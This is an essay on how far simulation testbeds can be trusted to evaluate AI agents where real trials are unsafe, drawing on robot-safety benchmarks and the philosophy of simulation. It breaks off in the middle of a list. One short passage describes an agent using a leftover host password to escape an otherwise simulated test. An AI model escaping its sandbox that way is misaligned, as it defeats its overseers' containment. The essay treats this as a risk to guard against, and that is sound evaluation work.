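# Credibility of simulation testbeds for evaluating AI agents where real trials are unsafe

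## What a simulation testbed is and why its credibility is hard to establish

A simulation testbed is an artificial environment where developers can run an AI agent and score its behaviour without real consequences. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions over several steps and uses tools, software or a body to change its surroundings. Developers like simulation because it is cheap, runs faster than real time and lets them repeat a run exactly. More importantly, some tests cannot be run for real because a failure would injure somebody, damage infrastructure or break the law.

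For example, *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve vision-language models by having them control a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction causes harm. In one scene, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. When asked whether this was risky, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, said it was. When given control of the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it shut the door and hit the cat. Another scene has the arm put a frying pan, just off a lit burner, on a baby. Across all the hazardous scenes, GPT-6 Astra judged 89% of the instructions risky when asked, but caused harm in 39% of the episodes when it controlled the arm.

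Anyone thinking of buying such a robot would want the same figure for a real kitchen. Measuring it directly would mean repeatedly testing the robot with a hot pan and a baby, which would be unethical. Even 3,000 trials without an accident would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Milder hazards raise a similar problem. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) treats real-world testing as the ideal, but points out that repeatedly staging dangerous situations is expensive and itself risky. The trials are therefore run in a simulator, but the one Chang and colleagues used doesn't model heat. In the frying-pan scene, "harm" means that one rigid object came to rest on another, which they call a spatial proxy. The testbed's credibility depends on how well such a result predicts what would happen in a real kitchen,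 and every testbed of this sort raises the same question.

### The parts of a testbed

Roboticists usually describe an agent's situation mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action turns one state into the next, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward. The parts of a testbed correspond fairly well to these components.

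The environment model supplies the states and the transition rule, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In practice, the model combines submodels that each represent one part of the real setting, such as how the motors respond to a command, what happens when two surfaces touch, or whether the stove is on.

The agent observes and acts through the interface. In the kitchen scenes, each model received a camera image, a second image from the arm's wrist, the outcome of its previous actions and the position of the gripper, but no object coordinates. It then either refused or replied with up to three commands, such as picking something up at a chosen point in the image. The interface also includes the wording of the instructions. Chang and colleagues ended the models' standing instructions with a sentence saying that the home was real, because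 without that sentence the models often called the baby a doll before acting on it.

Scenarios are the starting states and tasks. Chang and colleagues drew theirs from housing and product safety standards and from home-insurance surveys, and added 12 safe control scenes to distinguish caution from incompetence. They began with 57 candidate types of hazard and kept 17. They cut some because a robot arm cannot cause them, and others, such as chemical burns, gas leaks and clothing that catches fire, because the simulator cannot represent them. They also dropped the hygiene category because the simulator cannot show dirt on a surface.

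The remaining component is the scoring rule, which is used to judge each run. In one fire scene, the rule checks after every step whether the burner is on and a tissue box is resting on it. Such a rule depends on an assumption about what would count as success or harm in reality, and that assumption can be wrong even when the physics is right. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this an objective gap and gives the example of a robot that inserts a part to the correct depth. The simulator counts this as a success, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

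When the agent has working software tools or a network connection, the boundary around the experiment also matters. An agent can use a password left on the host machine to get out of a test in which everything else is simulated. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes this boundary in its formal definition, along with the monitors that record a run and the means of stopping it.

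Testbeds differ mainly in what the environment model consists of:

- Physics simulators compute motion and contact from equations. MuJoCo, the engine under the kitchen scenes, is one, and CARLA does the same job for driving.
- Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, let an agent attack or defend computers that nobody depends on. Unless the range includes a model of the plant behind the network, a successful attack in it has no physical consequence to measure.
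- Simulated people stand in for bystanders, customers or patients (engineers test insulin-dosing software on simulated diabetics, for instance). In robot simulators they are typically simple figures with predefined movements and basic reactions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for something far more ambitious, populations of advanced AI agents that interact over long periods.
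- Emulated tools are imitation websites, programming interfaces and other services. WebArena and ToolSandbox are examples.
- Learned world models are neural networks that generate what happens next, often as video. Singh and colleagues warn that a generated sequence can look right and still violate conservation laws, and that the developers of one such model, Cosmos, themselves report physical inaccuracies in scenes with a lot of contact.

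Many testbeds mix these.

### The vocabulary of trust

Engineers and philosophers use a handful of terms for the relation between a simulation and the world, and they are easy to run together.

- The target is the real system or setting about which the simulation should tell its users something. Here it is an actual kitchen, with an actual arm, cat and microwave.
- Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles its target in a named respect. A simulated kitchen can look like a photograph and have no thermal fidelity whatever.
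- Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the model its builders intended. Chang and colleagues left the robot idle in all 103 scenes, and the program recorded no harm; they then forced each scene into its goal state, and the program recorded harm in all 91 hazardous scenes and in none of the controls.
- Validation checks that the model represents the target well enough for the intended use. An engineer could press a real hot pan against artificial skin and compare the damage with the simulated kind.
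- Credibility is how far the evidence justifies relying on a result for a stated decision. The kitchen scores may be good enough for choosing which model to work on next and nowhere near good enough for selling the robot to a family with a baby.
- The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent performs in simulation and in the target. An arm that hits the cat in 1% of simulated runs and 6% of real ones has a gap of five points.

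Published papers do not always use the terms this way. Chang and colleagues use the heading "validation" for both their idle-robot check and a second check, in which three people watched 100 sampled episodes. The majority agreed with the automatic judge on 98 of them, which is good evidence that the judge is accurate. But the three people were watching simulated footage, so this second check is still closer to verification as defined above.

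Credibility is the most demanding of these notions because it depends on how the result will be used. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains the US Food and Drug Administration's approach. Manufacturers first state a question about the real world, which must be narrower than "Is the device safe?" They then describe the context of use, meaning what the model contributes to the answer and what other evidence will bear on it. After both steps, they ask how bad a wrong decision would be and therefore how much evidence the model needs.

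The sim-to-real gap has a formal definition, and its details matter for safety. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the difference between two environments, which they call the reality gap, from the difference in how one agent performs in them, which they call the performance gap. If π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less, the performance gap is

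|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

One gap can be large while the other is small. As Aljalbout and colleagues note, a simulator need not be a perfect copy to be useful, because an agent that tolerates differences between environments may do equally well in both. For a safety test, though, the formula leaves out two things. First, it takes the absolute value, so a simulator that is too harsh gets the same score as one that is too lenient, but only the lenient one produces false clearances, in which an agent passes in simulation and fails in the target. Second, J is an average, so an agent could earn the same J in both environments even if its rare disasters happen only in the real one.

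Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical false clearance, in which a robot passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on real hardware. The simulator idealised the gripper's flexibility and omitted the small timing irregularities of a real controller. Either simplification could have hidden the fault.

### Leaving out, simplifying, and putting in something false

No simulator is free of inaccuracy. It comes in at least three kinds, which affect credibility differently.

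Builders sometimes leave things out of a simulator. The kitchen scenes have no heat, fire or breakage. Most robot simulators leave out batteries, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, because battery behaviour depends on load, temperature and age in ways that are hard to model. A real robot whose voltage sags under load has less force in its joints than the simulated one. An omission can make a simulator unable to answer a whole question, and the scores do not reveal this. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) points out that most simulators do not model damage at all, so a robot can complete its task by breaking things and still get full marks.

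Their own remedy is an example of simplifying. They give every object a health score that starts at 100 and falls with impacts, heat or spilled liquid. While an object's temperature T is above a threshold T_hot, it loses Λ × (T − T_hot) points at each time step, where the user sets Λ for the material. The underlying simulator keeps only one temperature per object, so the handle of a pan is exactly as hot as its base. This is a coarse version of something that does happen, and somebody could refine it with more computing time and better data on materials.

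The third kind is stranger. Builders sometimes put in something that they know to be false, because the simulation works better with it. Contact between solid bodies is the standard case in robotics. Without friction, the idealised law for two hard surfaces fits on one line:

gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0

Two surfaces are either apart and exert no force on each other, or they touch and may push. Friction turns this into a problem that is hard to solve and can have several solutions. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains how widely used simulators avoid this by solving a relaxed, convex version, which computers can handle quickly and reliably. The relaxation causes artifacts in which a sliding object lifts slightly off the surface and an object that should stay still slowly creeps.

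According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), one relaxation of this kind lets force act across an empty gap roughly equal to the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. With a step of two milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of one metre per second, the gap is one millimetre. The paper also cites a test in which a simulated Atlas humanoid drops to the floor and MuJoCo lets the bodies overlap by tens of millimetres. A one-millimetre gap hardly matters when judging whether a microwave door reaches a cat, but it could matter a good deal when judging how hard a gripper squeezes a finger.

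MuJoCo's developers would object to the word "false". *Computation*, the manual's chapter on MuJoCo's mathematics, concedes that the artifacts are "numerically small yet undesirable", but treats the hard-contact law and MuJoCo's own as two different approximations to reality. It argues that MuJoCo's law is more realistic for soft contacts because all real materials give a little. That is a fair point, and the line between simplifying and falsifying is not sharp. Still, force across an empty gap is hard to describe as a coarse version of anything in the target. The philosopher Eric Winsberg uses the term "falsifications" for deliberate untruths that make a simulation's results more reliable. The relaxed contact law at least partly fits that description, although its developers also wanted speed.

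A simulation's credibility cannot simply be the sum of its submodels' fidelity, because a falsification can help the program find a single solution. Replacing the relaxed contact law with the strict one makes the model more faithful to the textbook, but the program may then struggle to find a solution or have to pick one of several.

### The central difficulty

The obvious way to establish a simulation's credibility is to compare it with its target. Engineers should do this where they can, and inaccuracies of any kind matter less if the final answers keep coming out right. But simulations are most wanted where there is the least to check them against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports Winsberg's observation that scientists usually turn to simulation where data are sparse and where experiments are ruled out for reasons of principle,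 practice or ethics.

Robot safety research shows this pattern, with far fewer physical trials than simulated ones. The benchmark in *LEASH* (2026) has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. Only 15 of the simulated tasks and 2 of the physical ones test hazards that appear mid-task, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell towards it. Chang and colleagues have not yet run physical trials and leave a physical version with stand-in victims to future work.

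Even careful measurements on people leave out the cases that matter most. For a project on robots that share a workspace with humans, DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports pressure tests at 29 places on the body to find the lowest pressure that hurts. The subjects were 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66. A simulation of a robot arm pressing on an adult's forearm can use such data up to the onset of pain, but to simulate a fracture, or contact with a baby, the modeller has to extrapolate or find other evidence.

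Trusting a simulation of this kind therefore requires grounds beyond comparison with its target. Winsberg holds that simulation techniques earn credibility through a long record of use, even when they are false as descriptions. Critics reply that a record earned elsewhere does not transfer by itself, and that each simulation needs its own evidence. Others, including the philosopher Wendy Parker, hold that a simulation need only be adequate for a stated purpose, so the evidence required depends on that purpose.

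## The view that construction techniques carry their own credentials

Philosophers of science have written much more about how theories are justified than about how they are applied. Winsberg (1999), in *Sanctioning Models*, argued that this neglect extends to simulation. An engineer who simulates airflow around a wing usually trusts the theory of fluids but wonders whether her program, with its shortcuts, gives results that hold for that wing. Winsberg developed an answer in several papers and a book between 1999 and 2010, and it is the fullest defence of trusting a simulation that contains known falsehoods.

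### The argument

The argument starts from how people build simulations. Winsberg's *Simulated Experiments* (2003) uses the example of a shock wave hitting a bubble of gas. Physicists describe the flow with the Euler equations, which cover a compressible fluid but leave out viscosity and heat conduction. Nobody can solve these equations on paper except in very symmetrical cases, so the modeller divides space into cells and time into steps, and replaces the equations with arithmetic. Even this fails without further changes, some of which contradict the theory outright. Winsberg calls the finished model a "mongrel offspring" of the theory.

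Theory alone doesn't justify believing a simulation's results, because the program departs from the theory. Comparison with observations isn't enough either, because people run simulations to learn about things they have not observed. Winsberg illustrates this second problem by adapting a remark of Wittgenstein's. You could use a painting of yourself as a mirror if you already knew that your posture matched the painted one, but then you would learn nothing about your posture from it. Similarly, a kitchen simulator that deserved trust only for accidents somebody had already staged in a real kitchen would be of little use.

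Winsberg's solution comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that experiments "have a life of their own". Instruments and laboratory procedures earn trust through use, and that trust can survive big changes in theory. Biologists relied on microscopes long before Ernst Abbe explained in the 1870s how a microscope forms its image. Winsberg thinks simulation techniques earn trust the same way. These techniques include rules of thumb for what to leave out, methods for turning equations into arithmetic, and even ways of plotting results and comparing them with data. A technique gains credibility whenever a simulation built with it turns out well. The results may fit accepted data, agree with pencil-and-paper calculations or physical intuition, predict something correctly, or help engineers make something that works.

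Finally, a new simulation gets some of its credibility from the theory behind it and some from the record of the techniques used to build it. Winsberg's example is the Piecewise Parabolic Method, a scheme for simulating flows with shocks. Physicists have used versions of it for laboratory gas flows, supernovae, convection in red giant stars and the development of the cosmos. It developed from methods of the 1940s, which each generation of modellers reworked for harder problems, much as instrument makers reworked the microscope.

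Winsberg's list of successes is generous because it includes results that look right to an expert as well as machines that work, which are much better evidence. This matters for robotics because some of the development of contact simulation took place in computer games and animation, where the whole aim was to look right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that phrases such as "self-vindicating" can suggest that a technique becomes trustworthy simply because people use it. A technique's track record is useful only if it includes the failures.

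### Artificial viscosity

Winsberg's main example is one of the oldest tricks in computational physics, a way of simulating shock waves. A shock wave moving through ordinary air at twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres per second, raises the air's pressure 4.5-fold and its density 2.7-fold, and sets the air moving at about 425 metres per second. These changes happen over roughly 0.3 micrometres, the distance in which a molecule has a few collisions. If the modeller's grid cells are one centimetre wide, the shock is about 30,000 times thinner than a cell. To fit ten cells across it, she would have to replace every one-centimetre cube with some 40 million billion smaller ones and take far shorter time steps.

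If she does nothing about this, the computed pressure and speed oscillate wildly around the shock. *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods* (2021) tells how physicists solved the problem. In March 1944, Rudolf Peierls suggested in a letter to John von Neumann that an artificial viscosity could smear the shock slightly and make it computable. Robert Richtmyer put the idea into practice in 1948, and it became standard after von Neumann and Richtmyer (1950) published *A Method for the Numerical Calculation of Hydrodynamic Shocks*. They added an extra pressure q to the ordinary pressure wherever the gas is being squeezed. *Astrophysical Smooth Particle Hydrodynamics* (2009) gives it in this form:

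q = c₂ ρ l² (∇·v)²

Here ρ is the density of the gas and v its velocity. The divergence ∇·v is the rate at which the gas spreads out. It is negative where the gas is compressed, and programs normally set q to zero elsewhere. The length l is the smallest distance the grid can resolve, about one cell, and c₂ is a number near one that the modeller chooses. The product l(∇·v) is roughly the difference in velocity between neighbouring cells, so q is tiny in smooth flow and large in a shock.

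This is a badly wrong description of air. Real viscosity comes from the motion of molecules, whereas q depends on the size of the modeller's cells. Halving the cell size cuts q to a quarter for the same rate of compression. The mathematical form is wrong too. *Artificial Viscosity* (2022) points out that physical viscous dissipation is linear in the velocity gradient, while Richtmyer's term is quadratic. In the middle of the smeared shock, the velocities of neighbouring cells may differ by about 230 metres per second, and the density is about 1.8 kilograms per cubic metre. With c₂ = 1, q is about 95,000 pascals, or nearly one atmosphere. Viscous resistance in real air compressed at that rate would be less than one pascal.

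But on either side of the shock the answers come out right, and it is possible to see why. Imagine moving along with the shock, so that gas streams steadily in at the front and out at the back with speed u. Mass, momentum and energy can't pile up inside the shock, so three quantities have the same value all the way through it:

ρu  (mass)

ρu² + p + q  (momentum)

e + (p + q)/ρ + u²/2  (energy per kilogram)

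Here p is the ordinary pressure and e is the heat energy in a kilogram of gas. Well in front of the shock and well behind it, nothing is squeezing the gas, so q = 0 and drops out when you equate the values on the two sides. The remaining equations are the Rankine–Hugoniot relations, which fix the jumps in pressure, density and speed whatever formula the modeller chose for q. *Supersonic turbulence simulations with GPU-based high-order Discontinuous Galerkin hydrodynamics* (2024), which still uses a version of the 1950 term, likewise notes that the term's precise value hardly matters for the gas behind the shock, because the conservation laws fix the total dissipation.

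The inside of the shock is another matter:

| Shock in air at twice the speed of sound | Real air | Simulated, with 1 cm cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure behind ÷ pressure in front | 4.5 | about 4.5 |
| Density behind ÷ density in front | 2.7 | about 2.7 |
| Speed of the air behind | 425 m/s | about 425 m/s |
| Thickness of the shock | about 0.3 micrometres | about 3 centimetres |

The simulated shock is around 100,000 times too thick, and the temperatures and densities inside it don't match anything in real air. A researcher could use this simulation to find out how far a shock wave pushes a wall, but not which chemical reactions start inside the shock.

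The technique has known flaws. The quadratic term alone leaves some oscillation behind the shock, so modellers usually add a second term, −c₁ρc_s l(∇·v), where c_s is the speed of sound and c₁ is another number near one. *Artificial viscosity Q errors for strong shocks and more-accurate shock-following methods* calls the method "tremendously useful" but reports errors of about 100% in some strong-shock calculations. For example, artificial viscosity overheats the gas next to a wall where a shock forms, and it causes errors when a shock crosses cells of uneven size. The technique still has a good track record, because after decades of use specialists know where it fails as well as where it works.

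### Vorticity confinement and silogen atoms

Two of Winsberg's other examples work in a similar way. Vorticity confinement deals with a grid error of the opposite kind. A coarse grid blurs the flow, so a simulated smoke ring or the swirling wake of a helicopter blade fades much too soon. To compensate, modellers add a force that acts around each vortex, in the direction in which the fluid is already spinning:

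f = ε (n × ω)

The vorticity ω gives the local speed and axis of the fluid's spin, n is a unit vector that points towards stronger vorticity, and ε sets the strength of the force. The force corrects error introduced by the grid. Real fluids contain no such force, and a modeller with a fine enough grid would leave it out.

Silogen atoms come from simulations of cracks in silicon. Chemical bonds break near the crack, and modelling this requires quantum mechanics. Quantum calculations for the whole crystal would take too much computation, so the modellers treat the surrounding material with classical mechanics, roughly as balls joined by springs. But cutting a cluster of atoms out of a crystal leaves the outermost ones with broken bonds that they would not have in the real material, and this spoils the quantum calculation. The modellers therefore place silogen atoms at the boundary, which are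 imaginary atoms that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mix the properties of silicon and hydrogen. Each one closes off a single bond on the inside, as hydrogen would, and behaves like silicon towards the outside. Nobody believes that such atoms exist, or even that they resemble the real atoms at the boundary.

Besides the relaxed contact law, robotics may have another example in the random noise that developers deliberately add to their simulators when training robots.

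### Reliability without truth

Many philosophers are scientific realists, who hold that a scientific claim that keeps succeeding is probably at least roughly true, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. Winsberg offers artificial viscosity as a counterexample. He calls it a case of reliability without truth, because physicists have used it successfully across a wide range of problems although it isn't even roughly true of fluids.

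To rule out lucky guesses, he sets three conditions on the success. It has to be systematic, with the technique working time after time for a whole class of problems. It has to be specific, with definite results that could have been wrong, such as a pressure ratio of 4.5. And it has to carry over to new cases that the modellers did not have in mind when they devised the technique. Artificial viscosity does well on all three, but a robot simulator adjusted until it reproduces ten filmed collisions meets none of them yet.

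A realist can fairly reply that artificial viscosity, although false, works because it preserves the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which is true. The history supports this. According to *Artificial Viscosity*, physicists had known since a paper by Rankine in 1870 that the jumps across a shock don't depend on the physical viscosity. Von Neumann and Richtmyer designed their term to satisfy the Rankine–Hugoniot relations, so they had a theoretical reason to expect it to work before it had a track record.

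This view also has experimental support. In *Convergence Properties of Finite-Difference Hydrodynamics Schemes in the Presence of Shocks*, Kimoto and Chernoff compared ways of building artificial viscosity into a program. One kind of program, which tracks the internal energy of the gas, settled on demonstrably wrong answers as they refined the grid. For certain schemes that conserve the relevant quantities exactly, they were able to extend a classic theorem that rules out this kind of failure. Both kinds of program contained the same false term, the artificial viscosity, but they differed in whether they kept the true part of the physics intact.

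I think the reply weakens Winsberg's general conclusion more than his practical advice. Conservation explains why the technique gets the jumps right, but it doesn't make the technique true. People learned from experience, not from conservation, how large to make c₁ and that walls will overheat. It is also harder to name the truth that survives in silogen atoms and vorticity confinement. Still, the reply gives modellers a reason to ask what any falsification preserves. Relaxed contact in a robot simulator preserves a limit on friction and the rule that two touching bodies push on each other with equal and opposite force, but it doesn't preserve the exact distance at which the force begins.

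Two other critics focus on Winsberg's notion of a fiction. Winsberg counts a component of a model as nonfiction if people offer it as a good enough guide to the part of the world it seems to be about, and as fiction otherwise. A rough map of a city is nonfiction despite its errors, while silogen atoms are fiction because nobody offers them as a guide to real atoms. The philosopher Adam Toon thinks this definition of fiction is too narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his counterexamples are historical novels such as *I, Claudius*, which are plainly fiction even though their authors offer them as good enough guides to real people in certain respects. If he is right, a component could be a fiction and still carry some information about its own part of the target.

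Purves (2013), in *Finding truth in fictions*, objects that Winsberg's definition depends on the habits of a scientific community, so it gives no answer when the community has no settled habit. His cases come from the study of fracture, where engineers sometimes calculate with an imaginary crack in place of the real one. Purves proposes checking whether the results improve when somebody makes a component of a model more realistic. They do if the component is an ordinary simplification, but may not if it is a fiction. For example, a silogen atom that behaved more like real silicon would make the crack simulation worse.

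The test needs care with artificial viscosity, because the result depends on whether the grid is fixed. On a fixed one-centimetre grid, reducing q towards the viscosity of real air brings the oscillations back, so the term counts as a fiction. If the modeller refines the grid at the same time, q shrinks with it, and the term counts as an approximation, since von Neumann and Richtmyer pointed out that a fine enough grid makes its influence as small as one likes. Cells of 0.03 micrometres would take too much computation, so "fiction" describes actual practice better.

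Neither critic disputes that false components can earn credibility, but Purves's worry about unsettled habits applies to agent testbeds. A researcher training a robot to stack boxes uses the simulated contact force only to keep the boxes from sinking into each other. A safety tester may treat the same number as a measure of how hard the gripper squeezed a person's finger. The software is the same in both cases, but only the first use has much of a track record.

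### Computational reliabilism

A later version of the view starts from a different problem, which is that a large simulation performs more operations than anyone could check in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that bear on its result. If trust required checking every step, nobody could trust a weather forecast.

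Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, answer with what they call computational reliabilism. They borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Applied to simulation, the principle is:

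If a person's belief in p results from a reliable simulation, then that belief is justified.

The person doesn't need to see inside the simulation, but does need reasons to think it reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation, which they regard as stronger than expert opinion because it rests on mathematics and measurement.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see which results they share. One team compared two quite different simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. The timing of the peak agreed very well, while the share of people infected differed by 5 to 10%.
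- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which they take from Winsberg.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

This improves on appealing to track record alone, because the sources can check each other. But robustness is weaker evidence when models share a simplification. If two physics engines relax the contact law in the same way, their agreement about a collision is little evidence about real collisions. Durán and Formanek also warn that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one.

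Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as error rates and how well an algorithm handles unfamiliar data. The second is whether the algorithm's builders drew on established scientific knowledge, and the third is whether the results survive debate and testing by the relevant community. His main example of why all three are needed is a neural network that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Durán considers it unreliable because it has no connection to existing knowledge about crime.

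Durán also makes a point that matters for safety tests: reliability is a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and a good record so far is only evidence of it. The range can turn out to be narrow. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local doctors. Similarly, a simulator with an excellent record on rigid boxes may be unreliable for soft objects.

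Computational reliabilism leaves two large questions open. Durán and Formanek give no way to measure how much each source contributes, so a regulator can't use the view to judge whether a good history makes up for limited validation. They also require the sources themselves to be reliable, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further objections. John Symons and Jack Horner argue that software errors are not randomly distributed, so testing a sample of the possible paths through a program doesn't support the usual statistical conclusions about the rest. A typical scientific program has more than a hundred million paths. Ramón Alvarado adds that people who rely on an instrument need to know how it fails. I find Alvarado's objection more serious for a test meant to catch a rare disaster, because a simulator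 could be right in 99% of runs and wrong in exactly the ones where somebody would have been hurt.

### The case for agent testbeds

The best argument for applying Winsberg's view to agent testbeds starts from the fact that the most complicated part of a testbed is real, whereas everything in a storm simulation is simulated. The neural network that controls a simulated robot arm is the same one that would control a real arm, so modellers only have to imitate its surroundings.

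People who build simulations can also check many of their techniques on harmless cases. For example, they can't close a real microwave door on a cat, but they can close one on a cardboard box a thousand times and compare the results with a simulation. The hinge and motor work the same way whatever is in the door's path. If the simulation keeps predicting correctly whether the door touches the box, that is a good reason to trust its predictions about whether the door would touch a cat. Winsberg describes this kind of transfer from cases that people can check to one that they can't.

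How much credit there is to transfer varies a lot between techniques. Four of them have been in use for decades or longer:

- Numerical integration moves simulated objects forward in small time steps. Carl Runge and Martin Kutta published their well-known methods around 1900, and astronomers were calculating orbits step by step long before there were computers. There are also theorems about the error. With the classic fourth-order method, halving the step cuts the error about sixteenfold; with the cruder first-order methods common in robot simulators, it only halves it. These theorems assume smooth motion, and motion stops being smooth at the moment when two hard objects collide.
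- Rigid-body contact in roughly its present form goes back to the 1980s and 1990s. Legged robots that learned to walk in such simulators do walk on real ground, which is a success of just the kind Winsberg has in mind. The record is much better for whether things touch and which way they move than for how hard they press.
- Queueing models date from 1909, when Agner Erlang studied telephone calls in Copenhagen. In the simplest model, a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 8 keeps each request for half a second on average. At 9.5 requests a second, the average is two seconds. Engineers can compare such predictions with real queues every day at no risk. But the simplest model assumes that requests arrive independently, and an agent that retries a failed request twenty times in a row breaks the assumption.
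- Statistical traffic models began in the 1930s and took much of their modern form in the 1950s. Here too a conservation law does a lot of the work, because cars don't vanish. Suppose 1,800 cars an hour arrive at a density of 20 per kilometre, and 1,200 an hour crawl through a jam at 100 per kilometre. The back of the jam must then move upstream at (1,800 − 1,200)/(100 − 20) = 7.5 kilometres an hour, whatever the individual drivers are like.

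The traffic models also show that a technique's long record of success may not be relevant to a new use. Their record is in predicting average speeds, flows and jams. Several standard rules for how a simulated driver follows the car in front make collisions impossible by construction. This does no harm to a congestion forecast, but a developer who tests a self-driving car among such drivers will never see one of them run into the back of it. The models' success at forecasting traffic is therefore almost no evidence that they can show how often the car would be hit from behind.

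Other parts of agent testbeds have hardly any track record. Learned world models, language models that play customers, and imitation web services built for a single benchmark are all recent, as are the rules that turn a simulated event into a harm score, such as the spatial proxy in the kitchen scenes. Language models pose a further problem because developers replace them so often. The physicists who reworked artificial viscosity kept its basic structure and knew what they had changed, but a tester who swaps one language model for its successor doesn't know what has changed, and it is unclear how much of the old record still applies.

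Most testbeds mix old and new techniques, so the credibility of each result has to be judged separately. In the kitchen scenes, the finding that the door hit the cat depends mainly on numerical integration and contact modelling, and Winsberg's view supports it. The finding that a pan "harmed" a baby depends on a scoring rule with no track record. Symons and Alvarado would not accept even the first finding until the simulation itself has been shown to be credible, because they deny that the justification for a method carries over to simulations built with it.

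## The view that each simulation must earn trust on its own evidence

Winsberg's critics accept that modelling techniques have track records but deny that a good record settles whether a new simulation built with those techniques is right. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, illustrates the concern, although it involved flight software and not a simulation. Engineers had reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so one number became too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The navigation units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

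### Models of open systems

The best-known statement of the critics' view is *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), which argued that no model of a natural system can be verified or validated. In the early 1990s, the US government was considering burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and scientists were using computer models to predict how radioactive material might spread from the site through groundwater. Modellers and agencies had started to call such models "verified" or "validated".

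They take "verifying" a model to mean showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where everything that bears on the result is stated. Their example is a writer who says that she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete because it didn't allow for such an event. If a friend instead finds her at home working, he can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have decided to work on a sunny day. Modellers would make the same mistake if they concluded that a model is correct because it matches the data, since a different model might match just as well.

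Groundwater is an open system. Nobody knows how easily water passes through every block of rock, and drilling enough holes to find out could change the flow. A household is open too, because the builders of a simulated kitchen can't list everything in a real one that might contribute to an accident, such as a wet floor or a loose rug.

Oreskes and colleagues think that observations can still confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable. The more numerous and varied the tests, the stronger the confirmation. The model of each particular place also needs its own confirmation. MODFLOW, a widely used groundwater program, may have no known faults, but that doesn't show that a model of a particular site built with it is right. Similarly, MuJoCo may be an excellent physics engine, but a kitchen built in it may have the wrong friction in the microwave's hinge.

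The paper also describes how some hydrologists adjust a model to fit one part of their data and then test it on the rest. Typically the rest doesn't fit, so they adjust the model again, which makes the test data part of the fit. The paper also cites a review of five studies that compared groundwater predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases, the modellers had used short records that didn't cover the range of conditions the system could produce. Five studies is a small sample, and slow changes in the target system matter less in a robot test, which covers seconds instead of decades. But a robot simulator fitted to a handful of filmed collisions has the same weakness as a groundwater model fitted to a few wet years.

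Oreskes and colleagues say that nobody can verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind, so their argument about truth does not count against simulations in particular. Part of the quarrel is about the word "validation", which many engineers use to mean only that a model is good enough for some use. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some modellers considered validation essential while others considered it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues' rule about who must supply the evidence is more useful. Where public safety is at stake, the modeller has to show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where that correspondence stops.

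### From a trusted method to an untested instrument

Some philosophers would put a lighter burden on people who use simulations. They build on the work of Tyler Burge, who holds that people are sometimes entitled to rely on something without evidence for it. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, explains the idea with a driver at a green light. She may assume that a car facing the red light will stop unless she sees it moving erratically. She doesn't need to know anything about its driver. Anouk Barberousse, Marion Vorms and Claus Beisbart have similarly argued that scientists may rely on a simulation that competent experts built with sound methods, unless something suggests it is wrong.

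Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject this. Drawing on the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can put their argument in four steps:

1. Reasons for trusting a method carry over to its product only if nothing that happens between the two needs evidence of its own.
2. Building a simulation involves many things that do need such evidence. Modellers choose parameter values, replace equations with arithmetic, write code and connect the parts.
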